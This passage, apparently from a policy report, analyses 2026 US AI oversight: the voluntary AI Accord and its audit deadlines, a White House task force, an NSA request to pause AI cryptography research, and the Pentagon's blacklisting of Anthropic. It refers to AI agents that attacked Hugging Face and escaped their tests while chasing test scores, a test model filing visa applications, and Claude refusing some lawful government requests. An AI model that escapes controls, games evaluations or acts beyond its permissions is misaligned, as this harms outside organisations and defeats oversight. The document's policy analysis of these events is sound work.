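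Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The monitoring should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that models do not “hack or access technical systems in unintended ways,” according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

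The promise about hacking addresses the July incidents directly. Good monitoring might have revealed hundreds of agents exchanging messages before they attacked anyone.

The Accord leaves most of the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write standards together. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the Accord's four layers of control requires the company to show it to the government or the public.

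The text says "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt these controls, but only six companies signed. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign, and neither did the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that regulators or private parties could accuse a signatory of unfair or deceptive practices if it broke its promises. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, could also act against a publicly traded signatory over a materially misleading statement. Insurers, courts and large customers may gradually begin to treat the Accord's controls as normal practice, which would affect companies that never signed.

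These legal routes work best when a promise is precise. It would be difficult to prove that a company's controls were not “robust,” the Accord's word. A missed deadline for hiring an auditor would be easy to prove, but the Accord originally contained no dates.

### The deadlines of December 3

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on a schedule. The table combines the White House statement reported by CNA (2026) with the security roadmaps described in The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

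| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from reaching other systems in unexpected ways |
| December 31, 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
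| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting “adds heft” to the agreement. The meeting does give outsiders something to check, because by early January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors and learn something even if they refuse.

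The deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for finishing an audit, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Nobody has set a date for the first completed audit, defined the “critical areas” that the controls must monitor, or announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

The schedule also leaves too little time for a thorough audit of a large AI company, because an auditor who starts work at the end of December will have about a month before the board committees meet. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the committees' reviews, so some committees may judge compliance with rules that are only days old. The first reviews will probably establish who is responsible for what but provide little evidence about whether the controls work.

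At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete will have grown by about 80 percent between the signing of the Accord and the end of January.

The December statement also addressed encryption, repeating the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries posed no “immediate and widespread threat.” Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This spares the government from running six separate channels, but officials may hear a common industry position when they need to know what happened at one company.

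### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will coordinate federal work on AI and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, chairs it. He and his colleagues report to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

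Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

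The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. It must report to Trump within 120 days of that meeting, by February 12, 2027, which is less than two weeks after the companies' board committees are due to meet. The report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

The Force has also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to conduct its own study. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the council will examine infrastructure and cybersecurity, biosecurity, and “model control and accountability.” The last topic is the closest to the July incidents.

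Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system through which companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders warned companies against “delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility.”

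They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. Bloomberg, cited by Stan, reported that participants in the first meeting had not discussed new laws or rules. The charter proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report security breaches and similar incidents. Until Congress passes such a law, the Force may have no power to make companies provide the reports it is asking for.

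The White House has not disclosed the Force's budget, the number of its technical staff or any power to inspect companies. Its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs, since the FTC can investigate deceptive claims and the Pentagon can choose which models to buy. A company may therefore take the warning seriously even if the Force cannot punish anyone. But all four leaders also run large agencies, which may leave them little time to read incident reports carefully.

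### What an outside evaluator can do

METR's work on the Hugging Face breach is good evidence that a private group can investigate a serious AI incident. METR had to reconstruct what more than a thousand agents had said to one another and work out why they acted as they did, which takes people who understand how agents behave when trying to score well on a test. It published about five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents. CAISI has few specialists to spare for an investigation of that size, and even the larger AISI planned to have METR review its July incident.

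An outside group can often hire faster than the government and pay more. It can publish without asking the White House and keep working on the same problem when administrations change. If the public mainly needs a competent account of what went wrong, METR's report suggests that someone outside government can write it.

But METR was explaining an attack that was already over. An auditor under the Accord is supposed to find weak controls before an incident, which is harder because nobody knows in advance which records matter. The company also decides what the auditor sees. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate after such a public failure, but a company with an unreported problem has more to lose by cooperating.

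The misconfigured tests at Anthropic show a different danger, which is that a mistake in setting up a cyber evaluation can harm organizations that never agreed to take part, because evaluators give the model tools and encourage it to attack. Anthropic stated in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Using more outside evaluators creates more places where such a mistake can happen and gives more people access to models whose safeguards are off. Government testing does not remove the danger, as AISI's July runs showed. An auditor should therefore check the evaluators' security as well as the developer's.

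The Accord's auditors also have a narrower job than government testers. They assess whether a company's “controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended,” so an auditor could truthfully approve the controls around a model that would be extremely dangerous if stolen. The Accord leaves the monitoring of the model's capabilities to the company. The phrase “as intended” is another weakness, because until the minimum standards exist, the auditor can only compare the controls with the company's own intentions.

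Other information is unavailable to auditors. A private firm working for OpenAI does not normally see intelligence about Chinese developers, so it cannot say how soon they will match OpenAI's model. It cannot ask a model classified questions about weapons unless the government provides the questions and a secure place to ask them. It also cannot decide whether the country should accept a risk its client wants to take.

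The most familiar objection to the outside audits is financial conflict of interest. CAISI's staff may have to sell their shares in AI companies before they test a model, but the Accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. It calls the auditor "independent" without saying what that rules out, so a firm that sells safety consulting to OpenAI might still qualify to audit the company. Companies will probably choose evaluators they already know, because they have only four weeks between the December meeting and the hiring deadline.

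### Who could judge an auditor's report

If an auditor reports that a company's monitoring of its agents works well, an official needs to know whether the auditor only read the company's written procedures or staged an escape attempt and timed how long staff took to notice. The official should also ask how many test runs the auditor examined, who chose them and whether the auditor could speak to engineers without a manager present.

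The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force made their careers in fields other than AI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes Clayton as a former SEC chairman and federal prosecutor, Ferguson as a former solicitor general of Virginia, Michael as a former Uber executive and Kupor as a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. All four studied law, and Clayton also has a 1988 engineering degree. They are well placed to notice a conflict of interest or a misleading promise, but they would need specialists to judge a technical finding.

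CAISI is the natural place to find those specialists, although it has lost two directors this year. The three senior CAISI officials who were due to move to the White House may be useful because they would report partly to Cairncross, who helps run the working group on the Accord. The National Security Agency has more cyber experts, but it may want to use the models the auditors are examining. The president's science advisers, a panel of outside experts, can say what a good audit should contain, but the panel is not designed to check six companies' reports every few months.

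Clayton has said he expects AI oversight to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve. Neither relies on companies and their auditors alone. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board under the SEC's supervision to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The Federal Reserve employs its own bank examiners. If the Force followed these examples, it would need a government body with enough AI experts to inspect the auditors and sometimes repeat their work. That body could be smaller than one that tested every model itself, but it would need some of the same skills.

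### The argument over self-policing

The administration argues that “it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility,” as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an Axios interview quoted in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Bessent called prominent AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist. Trump said he was seeing “tremendous self-policing” and wants to avoid rules that might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

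Officials usually make a weaker version of this argument than they could. A company can monitor every training run and test as it happens, while government testers see a model for a few weeks. The company can also change its controls the day after an incident, whereas a regulation written for one generation of agents might be out of date by the time it took effect. An administration with a few dozen specialists would also struggle to write a good regulation. The threat of a law gives the companies a further reason to keep their promises, since the Accord says that “it may make sense to codify these steps” over time.

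Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, accepts part of this argument. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he writes that self-regulation can be effective but that safety, security and public trust also require collaboration with the government and others.

Self-policing is weak because careful controls take time and money, and a company that pauses a test gives its rivals a chance to catch up. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic already had large safety and security teams and strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into other organizations, yet their agents did it anyway. The companies had good intentions, but more promises may help if they lead to better monitoring.

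Democrats in Congress have objected mainly to the lack of legal force. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had praised the June review order, part of the administration's earlier voluntary approach, but also had criticisms. The objection about durability is hard to answer because a later president could ignore the Accord, and a company could withdraw from it after a change of leadership.

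Some of the companies want more than the administration has offered. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in June that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise." On September 9, less than three weeks before the Accord, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

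A federal law could benefit OpenAI commercially, because it would bind competitors that did not sign the Accord and a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one. The proposal could still be a good one, since if every frontier developer had to meet the same minimum standards, none would lose ground to American rivals by following them. The government would then need people who could judge whether companies had complied and whether the standards were strict enough to have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

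## The NSA and AI discoveries in cryptography

The signatories of the Accord promised to monitor what their models can do. In the autumn of 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, to pause an entire line of research in cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. The NSA has worked on cryptography since it was founded in 1952.

### How mathematics alone can weaken a code

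Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never met communicate securely. Each has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that it keeps secret. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* explains that when someone opens a web page, this method lets the computers agree on a key for encrypting the data they exchange and lets the website sign its messages to prove that it is, for example, the user's bank. Both uses are secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. With RSA, a widely used system, that would mean finding the two large prime numbers whose product is published. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common type, relies on a different mathematical problem.

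Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. The best known general attack on P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, takes about 2^128 steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish. If a mathematician or an AI model found a method that took 2^80 steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. Quantum computers are a threat because they could run shortcuts mathematicians already know, but a new shortcut might run on ordinary computers.

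### The published papers and the secret findings

Two sets of discoveries became public knowledge within three days, and many people confused them.

Anthropic published the first set of results, on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Their security is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Knodel (2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*), Anthropic privately shared its results with several cryptographers in November. Matishak and Martin (2026, *Feds*) report that the US government also saw them in advance. *Nature* ran a story on November 26 speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and Anthropic released four papers on November 30.

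The papers describe how a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems faster than anyone had thought possible. But ANI's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems* notes that the method is slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use, so its advantage would appear only for enormous keys. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, found no practical break of either standard. Anthropic still said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics.

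The government disclosed the existence of the second set of discoveries on December 2, but not its contents. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said in *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning did not concern Anthropic's published work, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

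The clearest on-the-record confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said “that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid,” as quoted in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans, so his statement may not be an independent check.

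According to newmoney's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries and worked closely with the government on the response. That account relies on unnamed sources, including two people briefed on the findings who said they did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects many websites and much online banking.

Outside experts have tried to work out what the findings affect. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that someone has found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for those curves and does not list RSA, and no official statement mentions progress in building quantum computers. Matishak and Martin urge caution, because the guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken and the NSA had never approved the listed algorithms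 under its current rules for these systems.

One detail supports Valsorda's reading. The NSA's older list of approved methods requires RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, but the new guidance allows 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment and makes no such exception for 256-bit curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier also wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though cryptographers may call a curve broken even when an attack would still take a great deal of computing power. Valsorda's reading is probably the best available, but no official has confirmed it.

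### “Significant” and “immediate and widespread”

On December 2 the NSA separately warned that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, were a “significant threat” to systems protecting sensitive information. That day's joint statement denied that recent AI advances were an “immediate and widespread threat” to the affected cryptography.

These claims do not contradict each other. The first is about how much harm could result, and it gives no date. The second rules out only harm that is both immediate and widespread. Valsorda points out that an attack could be possible now but so expensive that few organizations could afford it, which would make it immediate but not widespread.

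The NSA was also addressing different readers, the owners and suppliers of national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* defines these as systems that handle intelligence, weapons, military command or classified data. Some of that data must stay secret for decades. Adversaries can store encrypted messages today and read them once they have a better attack, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later." An attack that is years away can therefore already be a serious problem for a spy agency, though much less of one for an online shopper.

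Part of the urgency also came from routine policy. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the president had in June ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and a rule requiring it in new national security purchases was due to start on January 1.

Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, endorsed the government's guidance. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, “Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal.” He added that he could not yet give all the details, according to AP's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

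### The reported request

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest summary. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small, dedicated team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. The request came before rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher.

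The report cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. As of December 4, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it, and it was unclear whether the companies had complied with the reported request to pause. Whitehouse's statement supports the claim that there was a discovery, but not the claim that there was a request.

Faisal cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI systems on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could “melt the internet.” If the NSA had made its request by then, Chen may have been carrying it out. If the request came later, OpenAI had already mostly decided to do what the agency asked.

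### Did expertise lead to the request?

Government experts are trying to catch up with the companies in most areas where AI is advancing, but cryptography is an exception. The NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that it has hundreds of codebreaking experts. The New York Times reported that the agency had itself spent recent months using AI to test cryptographic standards.

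The history of the US Data Encryption Standard gives a better idea of how far ahead the NSA can be. In the 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the standard. Its researchers had discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and they built the cipher to resist it. The NSA already knew the method, and after discussions with the agency, IBM kept it secret. Academic researchers published it only in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, described these events in 1994. But a Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had also convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. The agency had the skill to strengthen the cipher, but it also had a reason to limit that strength because it wanted to read other people's messages.

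That skill helps explain why companies would take an alarming result to the NSA, and why the agency could issue detailed guidance so quickly. It does not explain why the agency would ask for a pause. An expert agency might just as reasonably have asked the companies to investigate further, so that everyone knew the full extent of the problem before replacing the world's encryption. Companies also don't need to respect an agency's expertise to agree to its requests. In June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the administration asked, although the government's model testers seem to have had little influence at the time.

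Secrecy fits the details of the request better. Having a small team coordinate with a spy agency is a sensible way to keep a method from spreading. The NSA would want that whether it feared foreign attackers or hoped to use the method itself. Soghoian understands that people briefed on the findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk.

Existing relationships help explain why the NSA could make the request informally and why it approached these companies. In 2023 the agency founded an AI security center within the unit that works with private industry, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). Defense One (2026) reported in June that the agency's red teams had used Claude Mythos Preview that year through Anthropic's early-access program until they lost access. The NSA also decides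 which models count as dangerous under the voluntary pre-release review. OpenAI and Anthropic may already have been discussing their findings with the agency by the time of the reported request.

The NSA's expertise probably mattered most in judging the discovery. Secrecy and working relations explain what the agency asked for, and how it asked, at least as well as expertise does. An agency with the same mathematicians but no spying mission might have asked for something else, so the case gives only limited support to the idea that expertise by itself leads a government to take a stronger role.

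### The review of academic papers around 1980

The NSA had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In the late 1970s, university researchers were publishing the first public-key systems. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, warned publicly in 1979 that open work on codes could damage national security, and the NSA considered seeking legal authority to restrict publication. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group in 1980 with members from mathematics, computing and engineering societies.

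In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of a voluntary system in which authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency would answer promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any changes it wanted. An advisory committee would consider disputes. Authors and journals could ignore the NSA's advice.

All the group's members agreed except George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who argued that restraints on private research were unnecessary and would harm it. In 1978 the government had placed a secrecy order on his patent application for a cipher device, then lifted it after protests.

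Some researchers submitted papers to the NSA for review, and the agency seldom asked for changes. This arrangement never gave the NSA control over the field, which kept growing in public. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it on the internet.

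The reported 2026 request goes much further than the 1981 system. Under that system, the NSA could comment on finished work, but researchers could publish it anyway. In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked companies not to do the work at all, except within a small team. The 1981 system also had published terms and a way to settle disputes, whereas nobody has announced terms for the pause.

A request is also more likely to work with two companies than with hundreds of professors, because the companies control the models, the computers and the researchers' access to both. But the companies have more reason than a tenured professor to stay on good terms with the government, which buys their products and has restricted their releases, so their consent is weaker evidence that they think the request is wise.

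### Reasons for a pause

A weakness in the mathematics of a common cryptographic algorithm is harder to fix than a software flaw, which a company can usually repair with one update. The weakness affects every product that uses the algorithm, and some devices cannot be updated at all. Even Cloudflare, which has unusually good control over its own systems, expects to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in 2027. Federal agencies have until 2030 to replace the key-agreement methods in their most important systems, and until 2031 to replace the digital signatures.

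Signatures are the more urgent problem if the attack needs no quantum computer. Planners put signatures second to key agreement because a forger needs a working attack at the moment of the forgery, and the planners assumed that no quantum computer would be ready for years. Xataka cites a check of 40 well-known websites, in which 37 used post-quantum methods to agree on keys but none used post-quantum signatures. Sixteen signed with P-256. An attacker who could forge those signatures could pass off a fake site as the real one.

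Further research could make an expensive attack cheap before these sites are ready. An attacker could also steal the method from a company, and it might fit in a short document, which is much easier to steal than a large model. Over the preceding summer, the AI companies had explained how their own agents escaped from tests. It is therefore reasonable to keep the number of people and machines working on such attacks small for a while.

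### Slower defense, rivals and unchecked judgement

Defenders learn which codes to trust by trying to break them. Knodel quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, as saying that “we must throw considerable resources in attacking today's assumptions” and in finding stronger foundations. Valsorda, for example, finds Anthropic's lattice papers reassuring because they suggest that the AI companies have looked hard for weaknesses in the new standards and found nothing practical. If a pause stops that search, the world will replace its encryption with methods that AI has tested less. The small team could continue the search, but the NSA would influence which weaknesses it looked for.

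Secrecy also slows defense by hiding which algorithms to replace first. A bank with limited staff, for example, needs to know whether to start with its elliptic curves or its RSA keys. NIST, which sets civilian standards, posted a statement on December 3 that named no affected algorithm. Large companies have asked the government to say more, according to newmoney. The government could identify the weak algorithms without describing the attack, whether or not the research continued. Its published list of methods to remove has arguably given skilled attackers a good hint while leaving less expert defenders unsure.

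A pause at two American companies does not stop other developers from finding the same result. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, expects a Chinese model to find it within months to a year. This is a guess, although Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months on earlier cyber tasks. If Wang is right, secrecy would last a year at most, or about a third of the time left before the 2030 deadline. That would still be useful if organizations protected their most important systems first.

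University researchers are working on these problems too. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an October preprint from Bochum, in Germany, that claims a faster attack on elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Other experts have not reviewed it. For a curve of b bits, the claimed number of steps is

2^(c × b / (log b)^(1/4))

where c is a constant whose value the preprint leaves open. For a 256-bit curve, using base-2 logarithms, c = 1 would give about 2^152 steps, which is slower than the attack everyone already knows. With c = 0.5 it would take about 2^76 steps, and the curve would be unsafe. The preprint therefore tells nobody whether P-256 is in danger today, but it shows how quickly others might follow.

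It also builds on a more general mathematical result that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October, which other experts are still checking. A pause limited to cryptography would not have covered that result, and a pause broad enough to cover it would stop much ordinary mathematics.

The most difficult objection concerns the NSA, which both protects American secrets and reads foreign ones. Wang suspects that the agency has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its approved list and advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum methods. The NSA gave quantum computing as its reason, and it may have wanted a larger margin of safety. Nobody has confirmed Wang's theory, but if it is correct, the agency let the public rely for eleven years on curves it knew were weak, and is now asking to supervise the people who found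 the weakness independently.

Outsiders cannot rule this out. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions.

Independent experts can examine a sensitive result before publication and give the public a clear verdict, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group did with Anthropic's papers. A similar panel with security clearances could examine the undisclosed findings and judge whether a pause is still necessary. The NSA could also announce which kinds of research the pause covers and when it ends, without revealing the attack. A short pause on these terms would be much easier to defend than an open-ended one that the NSA will not acknowledge.

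## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the power to compel

The NSA reportedly asked two companies for a pause, and they could have refused. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, without two restrictions in the company's contract. When Anthropic would not drop them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize defense contracts. The department barred Anthropic from its supply chain instead of invoking the act, so the dispute has not tested whether the act covers the training or the weights of an AI model.

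### From a contract term to a blacklist

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified government networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

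The Pentagon first agreed to these terms. But in January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

Officials also had practical complaints. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes court records of Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work but kept the two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation made officials more worried that Claude might not perform when a commander needed it.

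Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, the company could lose its contract, be designated a supply chain risk, or face an order under the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the last two threats hard to reconcile. A supply chain risk is something the military should avoid, while an order under the act would treat Claude as essential to national defense.

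Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently given up on the act. Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth issued a formal determination on March 3. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in defense work. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is the first American company to receive a label the government more commonly uses for foreign adversaries.

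### Two courts and two definitions of risk

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the narrower statute, which defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by “an adversary.” She found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that definition. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government wanted “to make a public example out of Anthropic” for criticizing it.

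On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that “any person” may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or “otherwise manipulate” it. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. The majority also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, concluding that the department had excluded the company for refusing contract terms. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

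The majority's reading could affect other developers, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. The department would still need evidence of a national security risk, but the court accepted that uncertainty about whether Claude would perform lawful tasks was enough. Testers could measure that uncertainty by recording how often the model refuses lawful requests and whether rewording them helps. A commander needs this information because a few refusals show only that a problem exists.

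Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary “virtually unchecked power” over contractors. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, pointing out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it.

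On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Negotiations had not ended the dispute by then, and Claude remained excluded from Pentagon work.

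### What the Defense Production Act allows

The government can use the act to give orders, but also to collect information or to bring companies together voluntarily.

**Priority contracts.** Under Title I, the president can make a company fill a defense order before its other orders. Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon first, with the same product it sells to other customers. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software.

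Title I also lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. In AI, the closest equivalent would be reserving part of a data center's computing power for defense. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

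**Information gathering.** Under Title VII, the government can require companies to report on their work. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used this power to make developers report on their training activities, safety tests and model weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold the government needed technical advice to set. The order required companies to describe their models but did not require them to change the models. Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

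**Voluntary agreements.** Title VII also lets the government and private firms agree on joint plans for national defense, with some protection from antitrust claims. Trump invoked this power for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News (*Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). AI companies could use such an agreement to coordinate security measures or a pause in dangerous research, but nobody could force them to join.

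Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress let it expire on September 30, 2025, and revived it that November. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), proposed moving the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and Trump signed the resulting stopgap law on September 2. He was still using the act in October to support petroleum production. The power to make voluntary agreements is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, but the powers to compel contracts and demand information will lapse if Congress does not extend them again.

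A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill might restrain a president less than it appears to, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

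### Could the act force a company to change a model?

The answer depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Suppose it wanted the Claude model unchanged but without the two contractual restrictions. Officials could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and the allocation power explicitly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, although neither side has an easy case.

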